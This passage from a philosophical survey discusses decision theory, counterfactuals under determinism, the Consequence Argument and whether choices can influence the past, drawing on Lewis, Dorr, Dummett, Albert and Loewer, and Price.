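- Personal decision theory: E(U(a, ε) | ε; m)

EDT and CDT use expectations averaged over the population the agent belongs to. Personal decision theory, Sjölander's proposal, uses the agent's expectation for herself.

To compare the theories, Sjölander takes the position of a policy-maker who could get everyone to adopt one of them, perhaps through education. He measures a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility if an intervention set everyone's decision theory to d. He assumes that people's models are correct where their theory uses them, and that a decision theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, he proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other on this measure, and that CDT does at least as well as EDT.

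Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking, and each person's utility is 1 if she does what is better for her and 0 otherwise. Followers of CDT who have a correct model of the population all smoke, so their average utility is 0.6. Followers of personal decision theory each do what is better for them, so their average utility is 1.

The assumption of correct models is very strong here, because personal decision theory then requires each person to know exactly what would happen to her under every option. Unsurprisingly, nobody can do better than people who know this and act on it. The contrast with CDT also depends on defining CDT by population averages. Lewis's formula uses the agent's own probabilities for her own situation, so a follower of Lewis who knew that smoking would be bad for her would not smoke. Sjölander suspects that some authors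 already had individual utility in mind, but reports finding no clear statement of this.

Newcomb's problem breaks the other assumption. Sjölander includes an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, because the predictor may notice signs of how she reasons, such as her eye movements or neural activity. Her decision theory then affects her winnings by a route that bypasses her act, and the proof that personal decision theory is best no longer applies. CDT and personal decision theory both lead to two-boxing, and EDT leads to one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which setting people's theory to CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT does better on Sjölander's measure if

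Δ < x / z

where x is the small sum and z the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If a change of decision theory has no effect on the prediction, CDT wins by $1,000. If it shifts the prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point, EDT wins.

A rule that randomizes may do better than either. If the predictor always expects the more likely act, someone who takes both boxes with probability 0.49 will always get the million, plus an average of $490.

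These results answer the policy-maker's question, but a causal decision theorist can accept them all and still make the same choice about the boxes. When she makes that choice, she cannot set everyone's decision theory or change the one she had when the predictor studied her. The framework also does not remove the difficulty about determined choices. An agent's ε includes everything that determines her choice, so in the model it already fixes which act she performs. Sjölander notes that an act has the same utility for her whether she chooses it herself or an intervention produces it. This is correct for the act she will perform, but the model contains no case in which she, with the same ε, chooses a different act herself. U(a, ε) has a value for a different act only because the intervention has replaced the equation for her choice.

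## What would have been different had you chosen otherwise

An intervention on a decision does not specify how someone whose decisions are determined could have come to decide differently. Suppose a person switches on her lamp at 7:00 on a dark morning. If she had decided to leave it off, something else would also have been different, and philosophers disagree about what.

### The past or the laws

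Let H be a complete and true description of the world's history up to some moment in the distant past, and let L be the true laws of nature, which are deterministic. H and L together entail that she switches on the lamp. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, builds a puzzle from this entailment. His example is a person who could have blinked once more than she did, but the lamp works equally well:

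1. If she had left the lamp off, H would still have been true.
2. If she had left the lamp off, L would still have been true.
3. Whatever follows from things that would have been true if she had left the lamp off would also have been true.
4. Therefore, if she had left the lamp off, she would have switched it on.

Dorr calls the three premises Past, Laws and Closure. All are plausible, since hardly anyone thinks that leaving a lamp off would have changed the early universe or the laws of physics. But the conclusion is absurd. The same reasoning also shows that every other truth would still have been true if she had left the lamp off, which Dorr calls Triviality.

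Someone who thinks determinism rules out real alternatives might accept Triviality, which implies that nothing in a determined world depends on what anyone does. Dorr answers that people easily reason about counterfactuals in simple deterministic worlds that contain only dominoes or billiard balls. They can work out whether a bell would ring if the dominoes fell, and it's hard to believe that this skill always misleads them. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, adds that many good scientific explanations rely on counterfactuals, and those explanations would also fail if Triviality were true, whether or not anyone in a determined world is free.

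Denying Closure is a less drastic way out. Gallow does this with a theory of counterfactuals that keeps both Past and Laws. Dorr considers two known reasons to doubt Closure and finds that neither applies here. The first concerns impossible suppositions, such as that a person is a poached egg, but it's possible for someone to leave a lamp off. The second concerns conclusions that need infinitely many premises, but the argument combines only H and L. Most theories of counterfactuals include Closure, so their defenders have to give up either Past or Laws.

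To soften this, they could deny that L would still have been true but not assert that it would have been false. Gallow points out that people who accept this middle position usually describe it with the word "might". So they would have to accept that the laws of physics might have been broken if she had left her lamp off, which is hardly easier to believe.

### The man on the roof

The same words can express different counterfactual claims, so before choosing between Past and Laws, we need to know which kind the puzzle is about. Frank Jackson published the standard example in 1977, and McNamara retells it in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Fred stands at the edge of a high roof and then steps down. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below him, so if he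 had jumped, he would have lived.

Both onlookers seem to be right, although "he would have died" and "he would have lived" can't both be true on a single reading. The first onlooker holds fixed that there was no net below Fred and lets his state of mind vary. The second holds fixed Fred's wish to live and lets the presence of a net vary. The second onlooker's remark that Fred isn't suicidal changes the context, and so changes which facts the listeners hold fixed.

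The second claim is a backtracking counterfactual, because it implies that the past would have been different if Fred had jumped. Lewis called the first kind standard. As Gallow notes, Jackson himself thought the second claim was false as a counterfactual, and that anyone who found it true was confusing it with an indicative conditional such as "if Fred jumped, there was a net". Most philosophers now accept both readings as legitimate, though McNamara mentions some who think they differ only in degree.

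"If the person had left the lamp off" can also be read both ways. On the backtracking reading, someone who knows her habits can say that it would have been light outside or she would have been in a contrary mood. If it had been light, the street lamp would have been off as well. On the ordinary reading, it would still have been dark and the street lamp would still have been lit, which matches the result of intervening on her decision. Causal decision theory needs the ordinary reading, because the person wants to know what her choice would bring about.

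Setting backtracking aside doesn't solve the puzzle, since Past and Laws both seem true on the ordinary reading. Dorr also warns against settling the matter with slogans. "If she had left the lamp off, the past would have to have been different" sounds obvious to anyone who accepts determinism, and so does "If she had left the lamp off, a miracle would have to have occurred." He suspects that "would have to" triggers a special reading in both, so neither sentence is a good guide to what would have happened on the ordinary reading.

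### Lewis's small miracle

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed theories on which a counterfactual is true if its second part is true in the possible world most similar to ours where its first part is true. To evaluate an ordinary counterfactual, we look for a world that has the same past as ours and obeys the same laws. If our world is determined, no world where the person leaves her lamp off fully meets both conditions, so a theory has to specify the best compromise.

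In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis ranked what matters for similarity, starting with the most important:

1. There should be no large breach of the actual laws, meaning one made up of many different violations in many places.
2. The region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly should be as large as possible.
3. There should be no small, local breach of the laws either.
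4. Approximate match in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

We can apply this ranking to three worlds in which she leaves the lamp off. In the first, nothing ever violates L. If the laws and the present state together determine the past as well as the future, this world must differ from ours in some detail at every earlier time, so it ranks low on exact match.

The second world is exactly like ours until shortly before 7:00. Then a few of her neurons fire in a way that violates L, so she decides to leave the lamp off. Nothing after that violates L. This small miracle counts against the second world, but it allows an exact match with all of earlier history, which matters more.

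The third world begins like the second but matches ours exactly again from 7:03. A decision to leave the lamp off has many effects within three minutes. The bulb is cold, the electricity meter shows a lower reading and the person remembers sitting in the dark. Replacing all these traces with those of a lit lamp would take a large and varied miracle, which is the worst defect in the ranking.

The second world is therefore the most similar. In that world, her room is dark at 7:02, and the street lamp is lit because the miracle occurs too late to affect whether it is dark outside. So Lewis's theory agrees with the causal model about both lamps. It also specifies how she would have come to decide differently, which the model leaves open.

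The breach is a miracle only relative to our laws. In the world where it occurs, L is false, so L isn't a law there. But a few philosophers, including Marc Lange and Boris Kment, hold that a law could remain a law in a world that violates it.

Lewis places the miracle slightly before the choice, so he doesn't hold all of the past fixed. Dorr shows why with an example. He was in his kitchen until 1 p.m. one day, but suppose he had started driving to Princeton at noon. If history up to noon had been exactly the same, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen into the car, and would probably have crashed from the shock. To avoid such results, a theory has to allow a short transition before noon in which he leaves the kitchen and walks to the car.

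### Dorr's microscopic differences

Dorr gives up Past instead. On his theory, if the person had left the lamp off, L would still have been true and the world would have been slightly different all the way back to its beginning. The differences before the last few moments would have been microscopic. The same people would have lived, the same wars would have happened, and it would have been just as dark outside at 6:59.

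Lewis doubted that two deterministic worlds like ours could stay only slightly different for long, because small differences tend to grow quickly into large ones. Dorr agrees that small differences grow, but argues that this helps his theory.

He starts from the fact that in our best deterministic theories, a small enough change to the initial state makes only a small difference for any given length of time. Let Φ(x, p) be the state that develops from state p after x units of time, and let d measure how much two states differ. Suppose that p is the actual initial state, and choose any finite time t and any small positive number ε. Then every initial state p′ that is close enough to p satisfies

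d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to t

So if the past is finite, some lawful histories stay as close to the actual one as we like until just before 7:00.

A simplified calculation shows how small the early differences could be. Suppose a difference doubles every second and must reach size 1 at 7:00 to change the person's decision. At 6:59 its size is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, and at 6:00 it is 2⁻³⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁴. If differences grew faster, they could be even smaller at these earlier times.

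This shows that there are lawful histories very close to ours, but not that she leaves the lamp off in any of them. Dorr concedes that in principle she might leave it off in none, though he thinks this extremely unlikely. Physicists analysing a roulette wheel find that tiny changes in how it starts can send the ball to any number. Scientists also successfully model the firing of neurons as random. Dorr takes this as evidence that almost any medically possible pattern of firing could follow a past macroscopically like ours, and one such pattern would lead her to leave the lamp off.

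He supports this with a conjecture from statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many particles. The conjecture is that, among all the microscopic states compatible with how things look now on a large scale, the large-scale past and future are approximately independent. Nobody has proved it, even for a simple model, but physicists rely on it to derive equations that have turned out to be very accurate. Dorr needs much less than the full conjecture, since a single suitable history is enough.

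His theory has difficulty with slow, heavy things. If a large comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, it would have been on a different course for weeks or years, and astronomers would probably have seen it coming. It seems to follow that the city would have been evacuated, but people don't normally imagine an evacuated city when they suppose that a comet had struck. Dorr suggests that we might be wrong about such cases. Alternatively, we could hold only the Earth's history approximately fixed and let the comet's history vary, with unlikely events stopping astronomers from noticing it. The lamp example doesn't have this problem, because a decision can change within seconds.

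An approximate match with the actual past is also enough for most ordinary reasoning about what would have happened. The claim "If she had left the lamp off, it would have been the first time this week" depends on what happened on earlier mornings, and microscopic differences wouldn't change that. David Albert and Barry Loewer also keep the laws, but their statistical-mechanical account keeps less of the past than Dorr's.

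The two theories agree about everything the person at the lamp would normally care about:

| | If she had left the lamp off, on Lewis's theory | If she had left the lamp off, on Dorr's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Her lamp at 7:02 | dark | dark |
| The street lamp | still lit | still lit |
| The world just before 7:00 | slightly different | slightly different |
| The exact state of the world at 6:00 | the same | microscopically different |
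| The actual laws, L | false | true |

On both theories, the light in her room therefore depends counterfactually on her decision. On Lewis's theory, the truth of L also depends on her decision, while on Dorr's, the exact state of the world at 6:00 does.

### The case against miracles

Dorr's main argument against Lewis concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending L. In a public debate, his opponent Nancy claims that L has isolated exceptions. L is true, and there is no glass of water on Frank's lectern. On Lewis's theory, if someone had put one there, a small miracle would have occurred and L would have been false. It follows that if someone had given Frank a glass of water, he would have spent his whole career defending a falsehood.

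This is very hard to believe. A defender of Lewis can say that our disbelief only reflects our attachment to Laws, the premise in dispute. Dorr accepts that the example won't persuade anyone who has completely given up Laws. He is addressing people who find both Past and Laws plausible and want to know which would be worse to give up. For them, the example is a reason to keep Laws if no equally good example supports Past.

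He constructs the nearest equivalent, in which Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that there is no glass of water on her lectern during this debate. On Dorr's theory, if someone had put a glass there, her career would have been devoted to a mistake. This is much less strange than Frank's case, because she chose to devote her career to a claim about that lectern. Nobody could devote a career, as Frank did, to a claim about the early universe stated in the language of physics, since any description precise enough to entail the absence of the glass would have to specify an enormous number of quantities to an absurd number of decimal places. But the actual laws, if they are deterministic, are probably simple enough to write down and believe.

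The argument therefore depends on the past being more complicated than the laws. Dorr admits that he would reverse his verdict for a world with a simple beginning and extremely complex laws, so he isn't claiming that laws are always more stable than history. That restriction is reasonable if the aim is to understand counterfactuals in worlds like ours.

Lewis's theory also has odd consequences for regret. It seems irrational for Frank to regret doing something, all things considered, if he thinks everything he cares about would have been worse had he not done it. Suppose he accepts Lewis's theory and cares most about not having wasted his career. After any foolish act, he can conclude that if he had refrained, L would have been false and his career wasted, so he should be glad he acted foolishly.

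The same belief distorts his choices. Dorr imagines that Frank has bought ten lottery tickets every time he has left the house. Suppose that having been right about L is worth 1,000 to him, that buying the tickets costs him 10, and that he is certain L is true. Let p be his probability that he will buy them. If he is going to buy them, L would be true if he bought them but false if he didn't, and the reverse holds if he is going to refrain. The causal formula with counterfactuals then gives

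U(buy) = 1,000p − 10

U(refrain) = 1,000(1 − p)

Buying is better whenever p is more than 0.505. Frank's record makes him confident that he will buy the tickets, and this confidence is enough to make buying them rational.

If Nancy accepts Frank's arguments, she has the opposite problem. She would like L to be false, so the formula gives a higher value to whichever option she thinks she is less likely to take, and expecting to take one option gives her a reason to switch. Dorr concludes that believing the truth about counterfactuals shouldn't put people in situations like these. Someone who prefers Lewis's theory could blame the decision rule instead, since the trouble comes from combining the rule with the theory.

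### The Consequence Argument

The conflict between past and laws is also central to the best-known argument that determinism is incompatible with free will. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument has the same structure as Dorr's puzzle but concerns what a person has a choice about:

1. She has no choice about the fact that H is true.
2. She has no choice about the fact that L is true.
3. If she has no choice about certain facts, she has no choice about anything they jointly entail.
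4. Therefore, she has no choice about switching on the lamp.

The course notes *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* explain that having no choice about a fact means there is nothing you could have done to make it false. The notes share their title with Lewis's 1981 reply to van Inwagen. Lewis wanted to defend the view that the person could have left the lamp off even if her world is determined. But his own theory implies that L would have been false if she had, so he seemed to be saying that she could break the laws of nature.

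He answered by distinguishing two abilities. In the strong sense, she can break a law only if she can do something that would itself breach L or cause a breach, such as throwing a stone faster than light, which she can't do. In the weak sense, she need only be able to do something such that, if she did it, L would have been broken. Leaving the lamp off is such an act. The miracle would have occurred in her brain shortly before she acted, so her act would neither have been the miracle nor have caused it.

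In the weak sense, premise 2 is false, because she can do something such that L would have been false. In the strong sense, premise 2 is true but premise 3 fails, as an example adapted from Dorr shows. Suppose that her lamp is on and that Quentin is asleep in another town, where nothing she does could wake him. Then it is true that Quentin is asleep, and also true that her lamp is on if and only if he is asleep. Leaving the lamp off wouldn't by itself contradict the first truth, or the second, which would still hold if Quentin were awake. But it would contradict what the two together entail, which is that her lamp is on. So she can falsify in the strong sense what two truths jointly entail without being able to falsify either of them.

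In his reply, Lewis relies on his theory of counterfactuals when he concedes that L would have been false. If Dorr's theory is right, L would have been true whatever she did, and she lacks even the weak ability to break a law. Premise 1 is then the one that is false in the weak sense, because she can do something such that, if she did it, H would have been false. A defender of free will who accepts Dorr's theory has to explain why this isn't an incredible power over the past. Lewis's distinction still helps here, because leaving the lamp off would not have caused the world to begin differently.

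Dorr thinks the argument is stronger in another version, where a fact is outside her control if it would still have been true had she done any of the things she can do. Premise 3 then follows from the principle behind Closure, so only the premises about the past and the laws are left to reject. But anyone who believes that lamps depend on decisions in a determined world has already rejected Past or Laws for ordinary counterfactuals. They need a special reason to accept the corresponding premise about what people can do. Dorr suspects that such a reason would be easier to find for the laws, which may be closely connected with ability, than for the distant past.

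None of this proves that she was able to leave the lamp off. Lewis assumes that she was and argues that the consequences of this ability are less extraordinary than they seem. Van Inwagen answers that acting freely in a determined world would require the ability to perform miracles. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis on this point but thinks that, given his view of laws, he can't rule out that people have the ability to perform miracles. She proposes to fix this with a broadly conditional account of abilities, in which what a person can do depends, roughly, on what they would do if they chose or tried to. Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts because, in a determined world, the person was never going to choose otherwise.

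Lewis left an outline of a different account of ability, which appeared after his death in 2001. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain in *Nihil Obstat* that, on this account, a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it. A locked door is plausibly an obstacle in this sense. The two sides disagree, more or less, about whether the entire past and the laws together could be one.

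### Dependence without influence

On Lewis's theory, whether the laws hold depends on the person's choice, and on Dorr's, the exact state of the world at 6:00 does. Each philosopher denies that she influences what depends on her choice in this way, but she would cause it if counterfactual dependence were always enough for causation.

In some cases, dependence on a choice clearly isn't enough for causation. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to go to the zoo today, on the only day he will ever have the chance. If he goes, it was true a year ago that he was one year away from going to the zoo, and if he stays home, it wasn't. That fact about last year depends on his choice, but his choice doesn't cause anything that happened last year. The example works because it describes last year by reference to today. The positions of particles at 6:00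 can be described without any such reference, so someone who denies that the person at the lamp influences them needs another reason.

Dorr first replies that his opponents have the same problem. Lewis's theory also makes the moments before 7:00 depend on the choice, because of the short transition. Lewis hoped that this dependence would be too indefinite to count as backward causation, since the transition could happen in various ways. Dorr doubts that Lewis's theory makes the dependence indefinite enough, but adds that if this defence worked for a few seconds, it should work for the whole of history. He also points out that the long-range differences on his own theory are only microscopic, whereas many accounts trace the direction of causation to patterns among large-scale events.

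Dorr also considers a universe that began in a perfectly mirror-symmetric state and whose laws preserve the symmetry forever. Both facts are simple, and he is inclined to hold both fixed when asking what would have happened otherwise. On that view, if a person who turned on her lamp had left it off, her mirror counterpart would have left hers off too, although neither causally influences the other. Dorr treats this as another counterexample to the claim that dependence is enough for causation, though he acknowledges that others find the counterfactual doubtful.

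The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* points out that facts outside a person's causal control can have logical consequences that are within her control. So a person who is choosing can't avoid the issue by holding fixed everything outside her causal control. When she considers leaving the lamp off, she can hold the street lamp fixed, but she has to let H or L vary. If either one varies with her choice but isn't under her influence, it's unclear whether she should count that as something her choice would achieve.

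## Whether choices can influence the past

Gary Drescher gives an example in which the distant past seems to depend on a present choice. Suppose the world is deterministic, and that a complete state of the world has property P if and only if the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being raised a billion years later. In a 2009 talk, Drescher imagines wanting, on a whim, the state of the world a billion years ago to have had P. He only has to raise his hand. If he lowers it instead, that state lacked P. He doesn't claim to change or cause anything in the past, but he says he has exactly as much choice about whether that state had P as about whether to raise his hand.

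Given the laws, whether an ancient state has P depends only on how its particles were arranged, so Drescher's example differs from Dorst's example of the zoo. But Drescher's example assumes that the laws would have held whichever way he moved his hand, as they would on Dorr's theory of counterfactuals. On Lewis's theory, if Drescher had lowered his hand, a small miracle would have occurred and the ancient state would still have had P.

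Even if P depends on Drescher's choice, that dependence gives him very little. The states that have P needn't share anything except that they lead to his raised hand, and bringing P about gets him nothing beyond what he gets by raising his hand. Influence over the past would be far more useful if it worked like lighting a lamp, which gives someone light to read by. In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake imagine holding a ticket for a lottery that was drawn yesterday but whose results aren't out yet. They ask why it seems absurd to do anything now to make it more likely that the ticket won.

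David Hume's definition of causation rules out effects on the past, because when events of two kinds regularly occur together, it calls the earlier one the cause and the later one the effect. Price and Weslake object that this definition doesn't explain why people shouldn't act for the sake of past events. If some act today would guarantee that a lottery ticket had won, its owner would have a reason to perform it, even if the act didn't count as a cause of the win.

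### The dancing chief

In "Bringing about the Past" (1964), Michael Dummett discussed whether an act that influences the past is conceivable. He imagined a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days returning. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunting ends after the fourth. He defends dancing for the last two days by pointing out that the young men have nearly always been brave when he has danced to the end.

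A sceptic can ask the chief to wait, next time, for a report from the observers who go with the hunters, and to dance only if the young men were cowards. If he succeeds, dancing will follow cowardice and the correlation he relies on will break down. This is the bilking argument, and it applies to any supposed influence on the past. Someone finds out whether the earlier event happened, then does whatever should have ensured the opposite.

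The test could turn out in other ways. The chief might find that his legs give way whenever he tries to dance after a report of cowardice. In that case, dancing isn't always in his power, and the cowardice may be preventing the dance. Or he might dance and then discover that the observers had lied. If this kept happening, he would have to conclude that he can't find out, independently of whether he is going to dance, whether the hunters were brave.

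Dummett concluded that the chief can't keep all three of these beliefs: that his dancing makes earlier bravery more likely, that he can dance whenever he tries, and that he can know whether the hunters were brave independently of his intention to dance. But he can consistently keep the first two if he gives up the last. So bilking fails when nobody can find out about the past event before choosing the act that is supposed to influence it.

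A defender of backward influence might try to do without this condition. They could argue that something must always interfere with the test, because logic guarantees that nobody will ever dance and thereby make brave a hunter who was a coward. In *A Neglected Route to Realism about Quantum Mechanics*, Price discusses the same defence of time travel and thinks that the bilking argument survives it. The defender has to predict a coincidence for every attempt at the test. If an accident stops the chief from dancing one time in ten, the chance that accidents will stop him ten times in a row is one in ten billion. Predicting such a run isn't contradictory, but Price says it is as close to a refutation as science ever gets.

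Drescher's example meets Dummett's condition. To bilk the supposed influence, he would have to learn whether the ancient state had P and then do the opposite with his hand. But if what he learned was correct, he wouldn't do the opposite. He is like the person who has to reveal her prediction to Ismael's contrary switch and can't reveal a correct one. The bilking argument therefore doesn't show that his choice has no influence on P. It also doesn't explain why the owner of the lottery ticket has no influence on yesterday's draw, since she doesn't know the result either.

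### A low-entropy beginning

David Albert and Barry Loewer look for the explanation in physics. They can't find it in the fundamental laws alone, because if those laws allow a process, they also allow the same process in reverse. Their account therefore relies on statistical mechanics, which connects the large-scale condition of a system, its macrostate, with the exact arrangements of particles, or microstates, that are compatible with it. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, sets out Albert's version, which has three ingredients:

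1. The dynamical laws state how each microstate evolves.
2. A probability measure states how likely each microstate is, given the macrostate.
3. The Past Hypothesis states that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy.

In a cup of coffee with half-mixed cream, nearly all the microstates compatible with the cup's appearance lead to more thorough mixing, so the laws and the measure correctly predict that the cream will mix. But both are symmetric in time, so they also imply that the cream was probably more mixed a minute ago and has separated by chance. Josef Loschmidt raised this problem in the nineteenth century for his colleague Ludwig Boltzmann, who had tried to explain the growth of entropy by probabilities. The Past Hypothesis solves it by excluding nearly all the histories in which entropy was higher in the past, leaving histories in which someone poured the cream in.

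The same reasoning lets us treat ordinary objects as records of the past, which Ismael used to explain why only the future seems open. Given the Past Hypothesis, a footprint on a beach was almost certainly made by a foot and was sharper when it was new.

Albert and Loewer then ask what difference a small local change, such as a decision, would make. They hold fixed the rest of the present macrostate and the Past Hypothesis, and compare the histories in which the person at the lamp decides to switch it on with those in which she decides to leave it off. At 7:00, the clocks, the newspapers and everyone's memories are the same in both groups of histories. These shared facts, together with the Past Hypothesis, make nearly the same large-scale past overwhelmingly probable in both. The future has no comparable constraint. By 7:02 her room is bright in one group and dark in the other, and the differences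 grow as she reads a page or goes back to sleep. Price and Weslake report Loewer's image of a tree with a single trunk in the past and many branches in the future.

On this account, people can't influence yesterday's lottery because the numbered balls, the notary's list and the organisers' memories already record the result. The ticket holder hasn't seen these records, but they are part of the present macrostate, and nothing she does now changes them.

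The Past Hypothesis also fills a gap in Lewis's theory. Lewis assumed that a world with a different past could come to match ours exactly only through a large and varied miracle. Adam Elga showed in 2000 that a tiny miracle is enough. If we take the actual state of the world shortly after 7:00, change a few particles in one place and follow the laws backwards, we almost always get a past in which entropy was higher than it is now and none of our history happened. A world with that past needs only one small miracle shortly after 7:00 to match ours from then on. Lewis needs something like the Past Hypothesis to exclude such worlds.

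### What the tree leaves out

Albert and Loewer admit that their account allows some influence on the past. If the laws are deterministic and a person who lifted a finger had kept it still, some atoms would have been in different positions billions of years ago. They regard this influence as useless because lifting a finger is compatible with an enormous number of microstates, so nobody could aim at a particular arrangement of ancient atoms or find out whether she had achieved it. Drescher's influence over P is of this kind. He can specify the past state he brings about, but only by describing what it leads to.

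Price and Weslake think this concession has larger consequences. Small differences grow, on Albert and Loewer's account, so a few displaced atoms billions of years ago could have changed a great deal since then. The influence of the finger would run back to the distant past and then forward to distant parts of the present. Albert and Loewer can answer that they hold the rest of the present macrostate fixed, which excludes histories in which the ancient atoms made a visible difference. But Price and Weslake object that this simply stipulates that a choice has no effects elsewhere at the same time, which is part of what the account should explain.

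The philosopher Mathias Frisch argues that in many cases the past branches too. He imagines a gas that began entirely in the left chamber or entirely in the right chamber of a container. Both beginnings have low entropy, so the Past Hypothesis allows both. Once the gas has spread evenly, a microstate that came from the left may differ only slightly, and in only one place, from one that came from the right. So if the present were very slightly different, it seems the gas would have begun in the other chamber, which is a large difference in the past. Such cases should be common, because gases and liquids are always settling into equilibrium.

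The person who filled the container will usually remember which chamber she used. Ismael's version of the account handles that case, because it implies that any part of the past that has left a large-scale record doesn't depend on what people do now. Frisch's example is a problem when no record survives. Albert and Loewer could repeat that nobody would know which molecules to move, but that explains only why nobody can exploit the influence. Frisch adds that the ordinary distinction between cause and effect is sharper than the one they draw and depends much less on the size of the events.

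Price and Weslake also consider a constraint on the future. Suppose God told us the exact final state of the universe, fifteen billion years from now. Nobody would conclude that trying to influence next week was pointless. By symmetry, they argue, a constraint on the remote past can't explain why trying to influence last week is pointless.

In another example with a closer constraint, a traveller at Aleppo airport at 9:05 has a ticket to Damascus, and it is a law that she will meet Death at noon. Death refuses to fly, so he is already on the road to Aleppo or Damascus. She can still choose whether to board, and her choice settles which road Death took earlier that morning. The constraint on her future limits her options but also gives her a new influence over the past.

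The argument from symmetry is less convincing for the distant constraint. The Past Hypothesis affects us now because entropy has been rising since the beginning, which is why the world is full of records. The matching case would be a world where entropy was already falling towards a special final state and the present was full of traces of the future. People in that world, if there could be any, might not think they could influence next week.

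### The standpoint of the deliberator

Huw Price's own explanation starts from the people who make choices. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that the difference between cause and effect arises from the situation of someone deliberating. He noticed that a person's choice may well be a sign of the past to others, or to herself later, but not to her while she is making it.

In *The practical arrow*, Price supposes that a craving for a certain kind of doughnut is a sign of a Berlin childhood. An onlooker who wonders where a woman grew up has reason to hope that she will choose that kind. But if she has forgotten where she grew up, it makes no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin. A choice made for that reason no longer reflects the craving, so she can learn nothing about her childhood from it.

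Suppose 30% of the customers grew up in Berlin, and 80% of these and 10% of the others choose the doughnut. When a customer chooses it, the onlooker should put the probability that the customer grew up in Berlin at 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77. If the woman chooses it in order to have grown up in Berlin, the probability that she did stays at 0.3. The correlation still holds in the other direction. If parents decide to raise a child in Berlin, we can still expect the child to crave the doughnuts later, whatever the parents' reasons.

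These are the same numbers that an intervention would give, but Price starts from the fact that people deliberate before they act, not from an assumption about which arrows to cut. When a person thinks of an event as the product of her deliberation, she takes its immediate past to contain that deliberation instead of whatever normally precedes such events. She still expects what normally follows them. Price and Weslake give the example of a silver medallion found in the sand. An inscription reading "CG 1753" could show that a Captain Greybeard died on that beach, but not if the finder has just engraved it herself.

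In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), Price concludes that causal concepts depend on the viewpoint of a deliberating agent, and that creatures in a different situation would apply them differently. Price and Weslake compare the direction of causation to the left and right sides of a street, which swap for someone walking the other way. Many philosophers find this too subjective. Price and Weslake answer that their main rivals have also given up the idea that causation has a direction in fundamental physics, and that only an account that starts from deliberation can explain why causation matters to someone making a choice.

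In her 2016 doctoral thesis, *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes turns this idea into a definition. One type of event, A, causes another, B, if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence that B occurs. Tamsin's taking her umbrella causes her to stay dry because her deciding to take it for that purpose is good evidence that she will. Fernandes follows Price in holding that deliberation undermines evidence about the past because deliberation comes before the decision.

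Fernandes explains why deliberation comes before decision. While people deliberate, their beliefs must not already settle what they will decide, but once they have decided, the decision must settle for them what they will do. She traces this order to a difference between what agents can know about the past and about the future, and leaves statistical mechanics to explain that difference. So she uses Albert and Loewer's physics, but denies that the physics alone can show why agents should care about the relations it picks out.

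Taken at face value, her definition implies that if Drescher raised his hand for the sake of P, he would cause P, unless the requirement of proper deliberation excludes the case. Deliberation spoils the evidence that a doughnut gives about a childhood because it offers a new route to the doughnut. But every lawful route to the raised hand, including one through deliberation, starts from a state that has P, so Drescher's decision would still be excellent evidence of P. Price and Weslake accept that there may be such exceptions. They think an account of causation should make influence on the past rare, but not impossible by definition.

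### An agent built from physical parts

If the direction of causation depends on agents, it helps to know what an agent is in physical terms. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a minimal agent. It has sensors that the world acts on, actuators that act on the world, a memory that records what both have done, and a component that learns how the sensor and actuator records are related. It also needs a supply of low-entropy energy, so it couldn't exist in a universe that had reached thermal equilibrium.

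Their simplest example is a device that fires particles at a small hill. Low-energy particles roll back to the device, while high-energy ones go over the top and never return. The actuator's record has a 1 for each low-energy particle fired and a 0 for each high-energy one. The sensor's record has a 1 whenever a particle comes back. At first, the device fires both kinds equally often. It gets a reward for each returning particle, so it gradually learns to fire almost only low-energy particles.

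An outside observer who can't read the records sees only a source of heat that has begun to emit less. Milburn and Shrapnel argue that such a description can't include causes. From the inside, the device has learned that firing low-energy particles makes particles come back. Milburn and Shrapnel conclude that causal relations are relations between an agent's records of what it did and what it sensed. These records are physical states, so the agent's perspective is objective in one sense, although every agent has its own.

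The difference between sensors and actuators depends on the direction of time. A sensor stays in a low-energy state until the world does work on it, whereas an actuator stays in a high-energy state until it does work on the world. Milburn and Shrapnel represent each as a system that jumps randomly between two levels. If an actuator's upward jumps occur at ten times the rate of its downward ones, it will be in the high-energy state 10/11 of the time and will fail to act on about 9% of the occasions when it should. Reversing the direction of time in their equations swaps the two rates, which turns the actuator into a sensor.

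An agent's distinction between doing and observing therefore depends on the thermodynamic direction of its parts. Ismael draws on a related paper by Milburn, Shrapnel and Peter Evans. She reports that in their model, any agent of this kind has an internal arrow of time that points the same way as the growth of entropy around it.

### Whether the asymmetry needs agents

Ismael thinks this result supports an asymmetry independent of agents. The definition of an intervention doesn't favour either direction of time, since one can cut a variable's ties to later events as easily as its ties to earlier ones. She argues that such an intervention would leave earlier variables unchanged, as long as the Past Hypothesis and the present macrostate stay fixed. Together the two fix every past event that has left a large-scale record, so changing a later variable adds no information about those events. In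 probabilistic terms, the two screen off the past from the intervention. Nothing screens off the future, because there is no matching condition at the other end of time.

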